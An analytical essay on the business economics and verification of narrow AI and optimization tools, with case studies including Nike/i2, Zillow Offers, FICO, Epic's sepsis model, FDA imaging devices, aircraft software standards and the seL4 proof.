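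UPS had made several of the same mistakes, including bad data and a plan that didn't suit the people who had to carry it out, but it discovered them in a test car and could spend another ten months on the problem. Nike's mistakes came to light in its warehouses, and its supplier, i2, took much of the blame in public. *Icarus i2 Falls* (Chandran, 2008) treats the affair as the turning point in i2's fortunes, though it was only one of several troubled projects. Customers quoted in Baseline's *A Fading Star* also complained that i2's software fell short of its vision. JDA Software, which made planning software for retailers, bought i2's rival Manugistics in 2006 and i2 itself in 2010.

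In 2001 Nike moved its sneaker planning to SAP software that relied more on actual orders than on forecasts, but kept i2's program for clothing. It also had people review the results, trusting the computer more for reliable sellers and their own judgment more for new products, where talking to retailers was more useful. An optimality proof would not have helped Nike, because the main problem was the demand figure, as in the shoe factory above.

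### When a general model writes the optimization model

General models can now do part of the consultant's job. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the model chooses the variables, writes the objective and constraints as code, runs a solver and explains the answer. The solver makers seem to regard this as help rather than competition. In Gurobi's 2025 survey of the field, 41% of respondents named data preparation or problem framing as a potential use, apparently of generative AI. In February 2026 Gurobi appointed someone to lead a laboratory that will combine AI with optimization, and its chief technology officer maintained that optimization was still the best approach to most decision problems (Gurobi, 2026). Gurobi has an obvious interest in that view, but it is plausible, because there is little point in having a general model search for a plan by itself if it can call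 a program that searches faster and proves the result.

Some of the general model's mistakes do little harm because the user notices them at once, such as when its code doesn't run or the solver reports that no plan satisfies the constraints. An optimization model that runs but describes the wrong problem is more serious, because the solver will certify the answer to that problem too.

Testers often score these systems by comparing the solver's final number with a known answer, which can miss such mistakes. Suppose a general model leaves the leather limit out of the shoe factory's problem. The solver still returns x = 3, y = 1 and a profit of $11,000, so the formulation passes the test. The next month the factory has only five rolls of leather. The best plan is now 3,000 pairs of shoes and about 667 pairs of boots, for a profit of about $10,333. The faulty formulation still produces the $11,000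 plan, which needs six rolls. To catch the error, a tester has to change the data and solve the problem again, or read through the constraints with somebody who knows the factory.

An accuracy score that sounds high may also be too low for unsupervised use. If 95% of a company's 200 planning models were correct, ten would be faulty. Each of the ten could come with a valid certificate, so the certificates would not show which models were faulty.

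How much of the bespoke cost would remain depends on where the money went. Writing down the mathematics was a small part of the work at UPS, where the published formulation takes 11 numbered lines, so a general model that wrote them instantly would have saved little. A model that could program might have saved much more, since UPS expected to need four or five years to connect ORION to its other systems. It might also have helped to correct the maps, a task that better tools had already cut from 17 days per route to six. But nobody had written down what made a route good, so the team had to learn it from drivers, planners and months of trials.

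General models will therefore probably remove much of the cost of writing and connecting optimization software, but leave most of the cost of finding out what the customer needs and checking that the software reflects it. That should make optimization affordable for firms that could never have hired consultants to build a model from scratch. A delivery company with 20 vans might get a working route planner in an afternoon, but still need several weeks of trial runs with its drivers to learn whether the routes are any good.

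## Narrow machine learning: margins, upkeep and survivors

With machine learning, a supplier can avoid the months that UPS spent working out what made a delivery route good, because an algorithm can find the pattern in past examples. But the supplier then needs the right examples, which can differ between customers and go out of date.

### Why a learned model is harder to sell than ordinary software

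A software company can write a program once and sell the same copy to everybody, but a machine learning vendor may need new training data for each customer. *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* (Casado and Bornstein, 2020), an investors' account published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gives the example of two car makers that want to detect defects. They may need different training data just because their cameras sit in different places on the assembly line. The account also describes a company that began every new contract by collecting data and adjusting its model. Vendors generally can't tell in advance how long this work will take.

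Rare cases also require labor. In some products that Casado and Bornstein examined, unusual requests made up 40–50% of what users wanted, and each further case cost more to handle and mattered to fewer customers. Many vendors used people to handle these requests, and a16z's *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* describes that labor as a burden on gross margins. A few start-ups found it cheaper to have people process the data than to run the model.

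Skipping the local work is also risky. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, supplied a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

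A model can also get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose a factory makes 100,000 parts a month, of which 2% are defective, and an inspection model catches 90% of the defects and wrongly flags 1% of the good parts. It raises 1,800 correct alarms and 980 false ones. If the factory then repairs its worst machine and the defect rate falls to 0.5%, the model raises 450 correct alarms and 995 false ones, so fewer than a third of its alarms are right. Somebody has to notice this and adjust the model before the inspectors start ignoring its alarms.

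In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) reported that learned systems were fairly quick and cheap to build but difficult and expensive to maintain. "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for the work a team creates for itself later by moving fast now. One cause is that a model weighs each input in light of all the others, so a change to one input can make the remaining weights wrong. In their example, a company changes its product numbers and feeds a model both the old and the new ones. A year later the company stops recording the old numbers, but the model still relies on them for some products.

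Sculley and colleagues also estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. They gave no costs and were describing Google's practice before coding agents existed. Agents can now write and repair much of that supporting code, but they probably help less when the outside world changes, because someone still has to notice the change and collect new examples.

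### What customer-specific work does to a margin

Casado and Bornstein estimated that AI companies had gross margins of 50–60%, compared with 60–80% or more for online software and 30–50% for service firms. AI companies often spent at least 25% of revenue on cloud computing, and many spent up to 10–15% on cleaning and labeling data. The margin estimate is anecdotal, since it rests on interviews with several founders. But Casado and Bornstein were investors in such companies and had reason to prefer a higher number, which makes their low one somewhat more believable. They also saw a massive difference in costs between start-ups that trained a model for every customer and those that shared one model across customers.

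The contract below is invented to illustrate that difference. A vendor charges each of 20 factories $500,000 a year for an inspection system.

| Yearly cost per factory | One model shared by all 20 | A separate model for each |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for predictions | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Retraining | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Labeling new examples | $10,000 | $60,000 |
| Engineers for rare cases | $15,000 | $120,000 |
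| Customer support | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total** | **$125,000** | **$325,000** |
| **Gross margin** | **75%** | **35%** |

Revenue is $10 million either way. If research, sales and offices cost another $5 million, the vendor earns $2.5 million with a shared model and loses $1.5 million with separate ones. It would need 14 customers to break even with the shared model and 29 with separate models. If each separate model also required $300,000 of data collection before it went live, recovering that would take about 21 months of gross profit from a factory.

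Margins at newer AI companies vary even more. Bessemer Venture Partners, another investor, reported in 2025 that the fastest-growing AI start-ups it studied had gross margins of about 25%, while a steadier group had about 60%. Many of these firms pay for each use of another company's general model, so the figures are only a loose update to the 2020 essay. a16z's *Questioning Margins Is a Boring Cliche* argues that a low margin at one point in time doesn't show that a business is unsustainable. That is fair for a company whose costs per customer are falling. The vendor with a separate model for each factory has less reason to expect improvement, unless the factories become more alike or cheaper engineering removes most of the cost difference.

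### Watson Health, Element AI and Zillow Offers

IBM created Watson Health in 2015 and spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies for it. Its best-known product, Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. A related project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas cost $62 million and was never used with patients. University of Texas auditors, who examined purchasing and offered no opinion on the science, found that it did not work with the hospital's new record system. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents that described unsafe and incorrect recommendations by Watson for Oncology. Doctors at one New York hospital had trained it largely on hypothetical patients, with the number of cases ranging from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer.

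In 2022 IBM sold most of Watson Health's data and analytics business for reportedly just over $1 billion. Part of its loss may be due to overpaying for the companies it bought. The best-supported explanation for the cancer product's failure is poor training data. The product had learned a few specialists' preferences from invented cases, and hospitals elsewhere had different patients, drugs and habits.

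Element AI, a Montreal company that Yoshua Bengio co-founded in 2016, raised $257 million to bring machine learning to large businesses. Much of its early work was custom projects for customers such as banks and insurers, which it struggled to turn into products it could sell repeatedly. The software company ServiceNow bought it at the end of 2020 for about $230 million, less than investors had put in, and wound down most of its customer contracts. Element AI was private, so there is little public evidence on its margins. ServiceNow wanted the researchers but evidently saw little value in the contracts, which fits the right-hand column of the table.

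Zillow had plenty of data. The property website used a pricing model to buy houses, which it planned to repair and resell within months. The home-buying business lost $881 million in 2021, and Zillow closed it and cut a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices. The Wall Street Journal reported that managers had also raised offers to buy more houses, so the model was not the only problem.

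A company can lose money this way even if its model is right on average. Suppose every house is worth $400,000, and the model's offers are 5% too high for half the owners and 5% too low for the rest. Owners who know what their houses are worth accept only the high offers, so the company overpays by $20,000 on each house it buys. Opendoor, Zillow's main rival, lost about $1.4 billion in 2022 when the market turned, which suggests that the business was risky no matter which company's model set the price. Zillow kept publishing free price estimates, where a $20,000 error costs the company almost nothing.

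### FICO's credit score

FICO, the company that sells the Xpress solver, earns most of its money from its much older credit score, which ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt. When a lender asks for a score, a credit bureau applies FICO's formula to the applicant's file and FICO collects a royalty. The same formula serves thousands of lenders, and one more score costs almost nothing to compute.

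FICO had revenue of $2.535 billion and free cash flow of $1.034 billion in the year to September 2026 (Sanders, 2026, *Fair Isaac (NYSE:FICO) Releases Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.41 EPS*). Its quarterly figures imply that roughly $1.65 billion of the revenue came from scores. FICO's *Form 8-K* (2026) gives revenue of $674.2 million for the quarter to June and direct costs of $87.0 million, a gross margin of 87%. Even if scores accounted for all those costs, and software and consulting for none, the margin on scores would be 81%. Research and development took another 8% of revenue, so upkeep costs little compared with what the company earns.

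FICO's margin is that high because its score is the standard measure of consumer credit risk, not just because the formula is good. FICO's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) credits the growth of the business partly to this position. Lenders and the investors who buy their loans need a common measure, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-controlled companies that buy a large share of American mortgages, long relied on FICO's. This gave the company great power over price. *FICO Just Stopped Giving Guidance as It Rewrites Mortgage Pricing* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that revenue from mortgage scores rose 72% in the last quarter of fiscal 2026 while volumes fell by a high single-digit percentage, so revenue per score must have risen by 85–90% in a year.

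That power is now under threat. On September 28, 2026, the housing regulator announced that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would use the same table to price loans whether the borrower's score came from FICO or VantageScore, a rival that the three big credit bureaus created. FICO's shares fell 26.5% the next day, and in October the company said it would cut about 15% of its staff. One bureau, TransUnion, is holding VantageScore's price at $0.99 until the end of 2028, while FICO charges $10 wholesale under its main program.

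Lenders have started to use the cheaper VantageScore, but it is unclear how many have switched. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that 37% of the conventional applications created in Fannie Mae's system in September included a VantageScore. But at least one large lender requires both scores on some of those loans, and FICO's chief executive says the company has lost no significant volume. Once (2026), in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*, reports that the regulator does not expect to finish introducing FICO's own newer score until September 2028. FICO's troubles suggest that a large part of its profit came from being the required score. They are not evidence that general models are displacing narrow ones, because VantageScore is as narrow as FICO's score.

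### Falcon and the value of pooled data

FICO's other long-lived product, the Falcon fraud detector, is strong because competing banks share their data. In 1992 almost 1% of credit card transactions were fraudulent, according to Machine Learning Times, and a small group of banks agreed to pool their records through a company called HNC Software. FICO bought HNC ten years later. Falcon keeps a profile of each customer's normal behavior and compares new payments with it, using fraud patterns learned from the pooled records. FICO says the network now includes more than 10,000 institutions and 4 billion payment cards.

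Pooling data helps with rare cases. If a new trick produces 20 frauds a month at one bank, that bank has too few examples to train a reliable model, but 500 such banks together have 10,000. Falcon still needs constant upkeep, but one revision can protect every member. Banking Day's *AI-Driven Defence* reports that the developers added profiles for debit cards in 1995 and a model for online purchases in 1999, and it credits Falcon with cutting fraud losses by 50–70%. That figure favors the seller, and banks would need to check it against their own records.

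FICO doesn't publish Falcon's revenue, but *Segment Information* in its fiscal 2025 accounts shows $740.1 million from all its software and $82.1 million from related professional services. Even if Falcon had earned all of that, banks would have paid only about 20 cents per card for the year. Services made up 10% of the combined figure, compared with half at the expert-system vendor Teknowledge.

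Investors disagree about how well data protects a seller from competitors. Casado and Bornstein thought it gave weaker protection than people expected, because customers often own the data and each addition to it is worth less than the last. *The Case for Specialized AI* (Chen and Burch, 2026), published by the investment firm Contrary, calls proprietary data the most durable advantage in AI. Falcon is a good example of that advantage, even though the banks own the records, because a rival with a better algorithm would still have to persuade thousands of institutions to share their data with it too.

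### Advertising models that nobody sells

Some of the most valuable narrow models are never sold as products. When somebody opens a page, an advertising platform has a fraction of a second to choose among many ads. In the simplest version, it multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by a model's predicted chance of a click. A $2 bid with a 1% chance is worth $20 per thousand views, and a $1 bid with a 3% chance is worth $30, so the lower bid wins.

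Small improvements are worth a lot at this scale. Meta took in about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, so better ranking that raised its revenue by 1% would have brought in $1.6 billion a year. The platform already has the click data and keeps the whole gain, so it has little reason to share either with a vendor. It also has to pay for upkeep. Sculley and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Google's click predictor, point out that a model can influence its own future training data. A ranking system shows the ads it predicts people will click and collects little data on the others, unless its owner gives up some revenue to show a few at random.

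Ad-selection systems do a narrow task and have made enormous profits, but their success offers little encouragement to independent suppliers. They also choose ads billions of times a day without anyone's approval, so they would satisfy a limit on an AI's breadth but not a limit on its autonomy.

### Could AlphaFold or a weather model have supported a company?

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, is probably the best-known scientific success of narrow AI. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, the year before AlphaFold's breakthrough, and its parent, Alphabet, could afford the loss. Governments and charities had paid for most of the training data, about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Replacing them would cost $17 billion at the commonly quoted figure of $100,000 each.

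DeepMind then helped publish more than 200 million predicted structures for free, so it never tested what customers would pay. A company that tried to charge for them would have had trouble, because scientists need to predict a protein's basic shape only once and a university team released a rival program of similar accuracy in 2021. Alphabet is trying to make money from this work through Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs instead of selling structures. In 2024, Eli Lilly and Novartis agreed to pay it $82.5 million upfront and almost $3 billion more if the work succeeds. The technique can evidently attract money as part of a drug company, but AlphaFold alone probably couldn't have earned back what it cost to create.

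A weather model has a better chance, because people need a new forecast every day and soon find out whether it was right. DeepMind trained GraphCast on about 40 years of past weather data reconstructed by the publicly funded European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2023 it beat the center's physics-based model on 90% of the measures tested, and could produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single machine. The center put its own learned model into regular service in February 2025.

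But anybody can train on the same public records, and both DeepMind and the center have released models for others to use. A private forecaster also needs up-to-date observations, which come largely from public satellites and stations. It could still make money by tailoring forecasts to wind farms or energy traders, but it would then be selling customer-specific work and bearing the costs of that work.

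### What the survivors had in common

| Product | Who shares the model | When the result is known | What a rival would find hard to copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO score | Most American lenders | Months or years | Its status as the standard |
| Falcon | 10,000 institutions | Usually days or weeks | The banks' pooled records |
| Ad ranking | All advertisers on a platform | Seconds to days | The platform and its clicks |
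| Watson for Oncology | Hospitals in many countries | Often years | Little |
| Element AI's projects | Often one customer | Varied | Its researchers |
| Zillow Offers | One company | Months | Little, since rivals also had price data |
| AlphaFold | Anyone, for free | When a laboratory checks | Little after 2021 |
| Weather models | Anyone, for free | Hours or days | Little |

The commercial survivors all use one model for a vast number of similar decisions, which spreads the cost of upkeep. Sharing a model wasn't enough for Watson for Oncology, whose recommendations didn't suit all the hospitals that used it. Quick results help a developer correct a model, but the FICO score has succeeded without them. The size of each mistake seems to matter more. A bad loan or a missed fraud is a small part of a bank's business, whereas Zillow tied up hundreds of thousands of dollars in each house, and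 sellers were most likely to accept its offer when it had overvalued theirs.

The last column reflects who keeps the money more than whether the model works. AlphaFold and the weather models are technical successes, but almost all the benefit goes to their users because nobody can charge much for something that others give away. These patterns are only suggestive because the table covers just eight famous cases, and a less visible vendor may have prospered without any of the advantages listed.

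Some of the benefits that Aguirre and Tegmark expect from tool AI are also more likely to attract private investment than others. Customized education involves millions of similar, low-stakes decisions, so a company could plausibly spread its costs across them and make a profit. Choosing treatments for rare cancers involves few patients and slow results, and mistakes can have serious consequences. Private investors have much less reason to fund such a tool, so it may need backing from a wealthy parent company or a government, as AlphaFold and the weather models did.

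## Verification: who pays for it and what it establishes

A company that sells tool AI has to persuade somebody that the product is safe, and it pays for the checking out of the same revenue as upkeep. Banks, hospitals, aircraft makers and armed forces already use narrow systems that people check under formal rules. Their experience is the best available evidence of whether tools that are easy to verify in principle get verified in practice.

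### Bank models

American banks use models to grant credit, price assets and measure risk, and from 2011 their supervisors expected them to have those models checked. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the guidance, known as SR 11-7, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, are independent of its developers and have the standing to get it changed (FDIC, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2024). Validators examine the design and the data, compare predictions with outcomes, and monitor the model in use. They are supposed to do the same for models the bank buys, such as a credit score, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret.

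The banks pay for validation themselves. RMA, an association of bank risk managers, surveyed 100 senior risk officers in 2024 and found an average of 175 models per bank. In that survey, 69% named cost as the main obstacle to doing more validation. In another RMA survey, of 53 institutions, the median was two model developers for every validator. If developers and validators earn similar salaries, a bank with that ratio spends about half as much on validators as on developers.

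Even a thorough review can miss a simple mistake. In early 2012 JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model of how much its London traders might lose in a day. Part of it ran on spreadsheets, and one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved the apparent volatility and made the traders' positions look safer than they were. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on those positions. Checks also tend to weaken after a model goes into use. *Model Risk Benchmarking*, Risk.net's 2026 study of 44 banks, found strong validation beforehand but improvised responses when a working model breached its limits, even at some large lenders.

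On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps most of the principles, but examiners will no longer criticize a bank just for not following them. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promises a request for information about how banks use such AI.

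Federal guidance therefore covers the validation of an American bank's loan-default model in detail, while the bank decides which controls to put on its general agent. If banks keep their validators now that examiners won't fault them for cutting the staff, they must value the checking itself. It is too early to tell whether they will, but in ProSight's 2026 survey, banks of all sizes wanted more validators than they had.

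### Medical imaging AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices in its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). About 76% were for radiology, including programs that mark suspected tumors on mammograms and programs that move scans with signs of a stroke to the top of a radiologist's queue. Growth has been fast. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* counts 331 authorizations in 2025 alone.

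Nearly all of them reached the market through the FDA's 510(k) procedure, which accounted for 96% of the list in July 2025, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in its intended use, technology and tested performance. For imaging software, this usually means running the program on stored scans that radiologists have labeled. The manufacturer pays for the tests, and the FDA reviews the results. The application fee was about $26,000 in fiscal 2026, a small part of the cost. The median standard application took 170.5 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos*.

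A program can find more abnormalities on stored scans without making patients any healthier, and 510(k) clearance doesn't require a company to test whether patients benefit. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* states its main finding in its title. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled, half of them within 1.2 years of authorization. According to *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, only 13 of the 43 had a reported clinical performance study, compared with about half of all devices. On those figures, the recall rate was more than twice as high for devices without a reported study. The missing studies may not have caused the recalls, because a careless company could both skip the study and build a worse product.

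An older generation of mammography software shows how long an ineffective tool can stay in use. The FDA approved the first such product in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, soon began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using such software on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues compared more than 600,000 mammograms read with and without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. For well over a decade, clinics had bought a narrow, cleared and easily tested product that didn't help. Researchers put its cost to the health system at more than $400 million a year.

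Newer software can do much better. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists using an AI system found 29% more cancers than those working in the usual pairs, and had 44% fewer scans to read. But public and charitable funders paid for much of the trial, and any rival could cite its results as evidence that this kind of product works.

### Who pays for imaging AI, and what became of its sellers

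An American hospital generally gets the same payment for a chest X-ray whether or not software helped read it, so the software has to pay for itself by saving time or bringing in patients. There are a few exceptions. From late 2020, Medicare paid hospitals up to $1,040 per patient for using Viz.ai's stroke software, but only as a temporary supplement for new technology. LumineticsCore, which detects diabetic eye disease without a specialist, has had its own billing code since 2021.

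HeartFlow is probably the best example of a company that grew on such payments. Its software uses a CT scan to estimate blood flow through the arteries of the heart, which can spare a patient an invasive test. Medicare pays hospitals roughly $1,000 for each analysis. In 2024, HeartFlow had revenue of $125.8 million and a gross margin of about 75%, but it lost $96 million. It had spent years and a great deal of money on clinical trials by the time it went public in August 2025, when it raised about $317 million.

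Larger companies bought many of the other sellers. In 2021 the scanner company Nanox bought Zebra Medical Vision, an Israeli pioneer with several cleared products, for about $100 million in shares, plus more if Zebra met certain targets. Tempus, a medical data company, bought Arterys in 2022. The most active buyer has been RadNet, which owns some 400 American imaging centers. It bought DeepHealth in 2020, two Dutch companies in 2022, and iCAD, a longtime seller of mammography software, for about $100 million in 2025. RadNet offers women an AI-assisted mammogram reading for an extra $40, and many of them pay for it.

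Like American Airlines and UPS, RadNet owns the operation that the software improves, so it keeps the gains from the radiologists' time that the software saves and any extra business the software attracts. An independent vendor has to negotiate with each hospital for a share of those gains. None of these sales shows that the products were inaccurate, and FDA clearance didn't protect their makers from having to sell.

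### Epic's sepsis model

Epic sold the first version of its sepsis model without FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals were using it before independent researchers published a large test. The model's inputs revealed some of the doctors' own diagnoses. In 2021 a University of Michigan team checked it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, missing about 1,700 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were right. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* repeats both percentages.

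Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, much better than the 0.63 the Michigan team found. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A 2026 review, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and arrived at 0.65, though results varied enormously between hospitals.

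Epic released a new version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and it outperformed the old version at all four. The score at which it caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that used another's alert setting could miss many patients or send its doctors too many warnings.

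How often an alert was right also depended on how common sepsis was among a hospital's patients. At Oregon Health & Science University, 64 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would catch about 38 of them and raise about 112 false alarms, so one alert in four would be right. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model was better at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, and would raise about 39 false alarms per 1,000 patients. But only 18 in 1,000 had sepsis there and the model would catch 11 of them, so a slightly smaller share of its alerts would be right. Neither hospital could have predicted this from a single accuracy figure supplied by the vendor.

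Hospitals have been slow to act on this evidence. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, 95 health care organizations were using the new model and more than 100 still used the old one. They note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them locally. But in a survey Paige Nong and colleagues published the same year, 61% of American hospitals with predictive models said they had checked accuracy on their own patients. A large minority was still skipping a fairly cheap test, since running a model silently for a few months costs far less than building one.

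### Aircraft software and ACAS X

Aircraft makers have to verify their software before regulators will let them sell the aircraft. For airliners, they have to satisfy DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, or offer equivalent evidence. The standard sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Level D has 26 objectives, while Level A has 71, and someone other than the developer has to check 30 of those 71. The company's own staff do most of the work, and the regulator's engineers or their delegates audit it.

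For Level A, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the result on its own. Suppose the software deploys a brake if A is true and either B or C is true. The three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations and needs as few as 11 tests. The tests, reviews and records still make this software expensive. Consultants who sell help with the standard have estimated that it adds about 25% to 150% to development costs.

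As at Warsaw, the main error that verification misses is a bad requirement. That is a serious problem for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing since 2008. It tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, and a computer used it to calculate the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds. No person wrote the entries in the resulting vast table, so a programmer can implement it perfectly without knowing whether the advice is good.

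Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins dealt with this by proving in which situations each piece of advice is safe, under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move. They then compared their results with an early version of the table and found conflicts, which gave the developers specific cases to examine.

A simplified example shows how much a safety proof depends on its assumptions. Two aircraft at the same height will meet in 12 seconds, and the system tells one pilot to climb. The pilot is supposed to react within 5 seconds, accelerate upward at 8 feet per second squared, and then climb steadily at 25 feet per second. That leaves 7 seconds, in which the aircraft gains about 136 feet, enough to clear a 100-foot danger zone. If the pilot takes 10 seconds to react, the aircraft gains only 16 feet. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to a pilot who reacts that slowly.

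A version for drones had a table of about 2 gigabytes, which its developers tried compressing into 45 small neural networks of 300 artificial neurons each. A Stanford team built a program to prove properties of these networks, such as that they would never advise a sharp left turn in certain situations. It proved several properties, found a counterexample to another and ran out of time on others. Proofs of this kind are possible for some narrow systems but far out of reach for leading general models, which have billions of adjustable weights. A drone maker could also have avoided having to verify neural networks by keeping the table.

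### Mathematical proof and its price

The best-known proof of a complete working program is of seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. In 2009 its developers at NICTA, an Australian public research institute, proved that about 8,700 lines of code matched their specification. They reported spending 2.2 person-years on designing and writing the kernel and about 20 on proving it, although 9 of those 20 went into methods and tools that later projects could reuse. At $100,000 per person-year, the proof cost about $2 million, or $230 per line.

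Proofs also have to be updated when the software changes. When the team added interrupts and a new way of managing memory, the changes took several months to design and program, and redoing the proofs took another 1.5 to 2 person-years. AI systems that write proofs should greatly reduce this work, but somebody will still have to decide what to prove.

The original proof assumed that the processor, the compiler and some hand-written startup code worked correctly. Later proofs also covered the compiled program and the kernel's protection of confidential data, but not secrets that leak through the time an operation takes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that use such leaks in the processor. The attacks did not contradict any of the theorems, but a customer who had taken "proved confidential" to cover the whole machine would have been wrong.

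DARPA tried these methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which began in 2012. Engineers rebuilt the most important software on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter, partly on top of seL4. They left much of the less critical code unproved. Professional hackers then had six weeks to attack the helicopter, starting with control of one noncritical part of its computer. They could crash that part but could not reach the flight controls from it.

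This establishes that the parts are well separated, but it is little evidence that the helicopter would fly to the right place. Advocates of tool AI seldom mention that a kernel able to confine a camera program would confine a general model equally well, because the proof doesn't depend on what the confined program does. Aguirre's proposal to prove properties of the software around a model is therefore realistic, but it isn't an argument for making the model narrow. A narrow model has an advantage only when people also need to check its answers.

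### Do buyers pay when nobody makes them?

Open Kernel Labs, a company that grew out of the same Australian research, sold an unproved relative of seL4. By 2012 it reported that more than 1.5 billion devices, mostly mobile phones, contained its software. A $2 million proof would have added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each device. Public money funded the proof of seL4 instead, and in 2021 CSIRO, the Australian science agency that had taken over the group, stopped funding it. A foundation, a university and several companies now support the work.

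Some companies do pay for proofs that no law requires. In 1994 users found that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions wrong, and replacing the chips cost the company $475 million. Intel then used mathematical proof much more in designing its arithmetic circuits. Amazon proves properties of the software that controls access to its customers' data, and Google's Chrome browser includes encryption code that comes with proofs. In each case a small component serves an enormous number of users, and its maker would bear much of the cost of a failure.

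HeartFlow, by contrast, paid for trials because insurers wanted to see evidence before they would cover the product. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect, since no law required the trials. But most imaging vendors could not expect a comparable payment and ran no such trials. Hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model could have tested it themselves, though a missed case harmed the patient and rarely cost Epic anything.

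The evidence so far is therefore closer to Tegmark's view. Companies pay for verification when a regulator requires it, when it brings in revenue, or when they would have to pay for the failure. There is little sign that customers choose a product and pay more for it simply because its failure rate is documented. Tool AI would face this problem most in uses such as hiring or policing, where the people harmed by mistakes aren't the customers.

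### Are narrow tools still easier to assure?

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that narrow tools are easier to check than general models, even though people often fail to do the checking. They use policing as their example. To build a narrow tool, such as one that estimates the risk that a person will reoffend, developers have to define the task, collect labeled examples and count errors. Others can then use the same definitions and data to check how accurate the tool is and whether it treats ethnic groups differently. A police force that prompts a general model has done none of this work, so any check is additional work that it can skip.

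Relins and Birks also doubt that human review is an adequate safeguard for general models. An officer can weigh a narrow tool's risk score against facts the tool didn't have. But if a general model summarizes a long case file, the officer can find an omission only by reading the file, which is the work the model was supposed to save. They conclude that police should prefer a narrow tool wherever one could do the job and the data and expertise to build it exist, and should record why when one couldn't. They expect that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, and they want police to pause operational use of general models until researchers develop ways to evaluate them for particular police tasks.

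This argument comes without an experiment, but the regulators' behavior supports it. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) reports that the FDA had authorized some 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, apparently none of them generative. The FDA (2026) was still collecting advice in October on how to evaluate generative devices. Bank supervisors left generative AI out of their guidance. The sepsis model also supports the argument, despite its failure. The model produces a number, and hospitals can later establish who had sepsis, so researchers could use the same test to show that the first version performed poorly and that the second was better. This would be harder with a general model that writes a paragraph about each patient.

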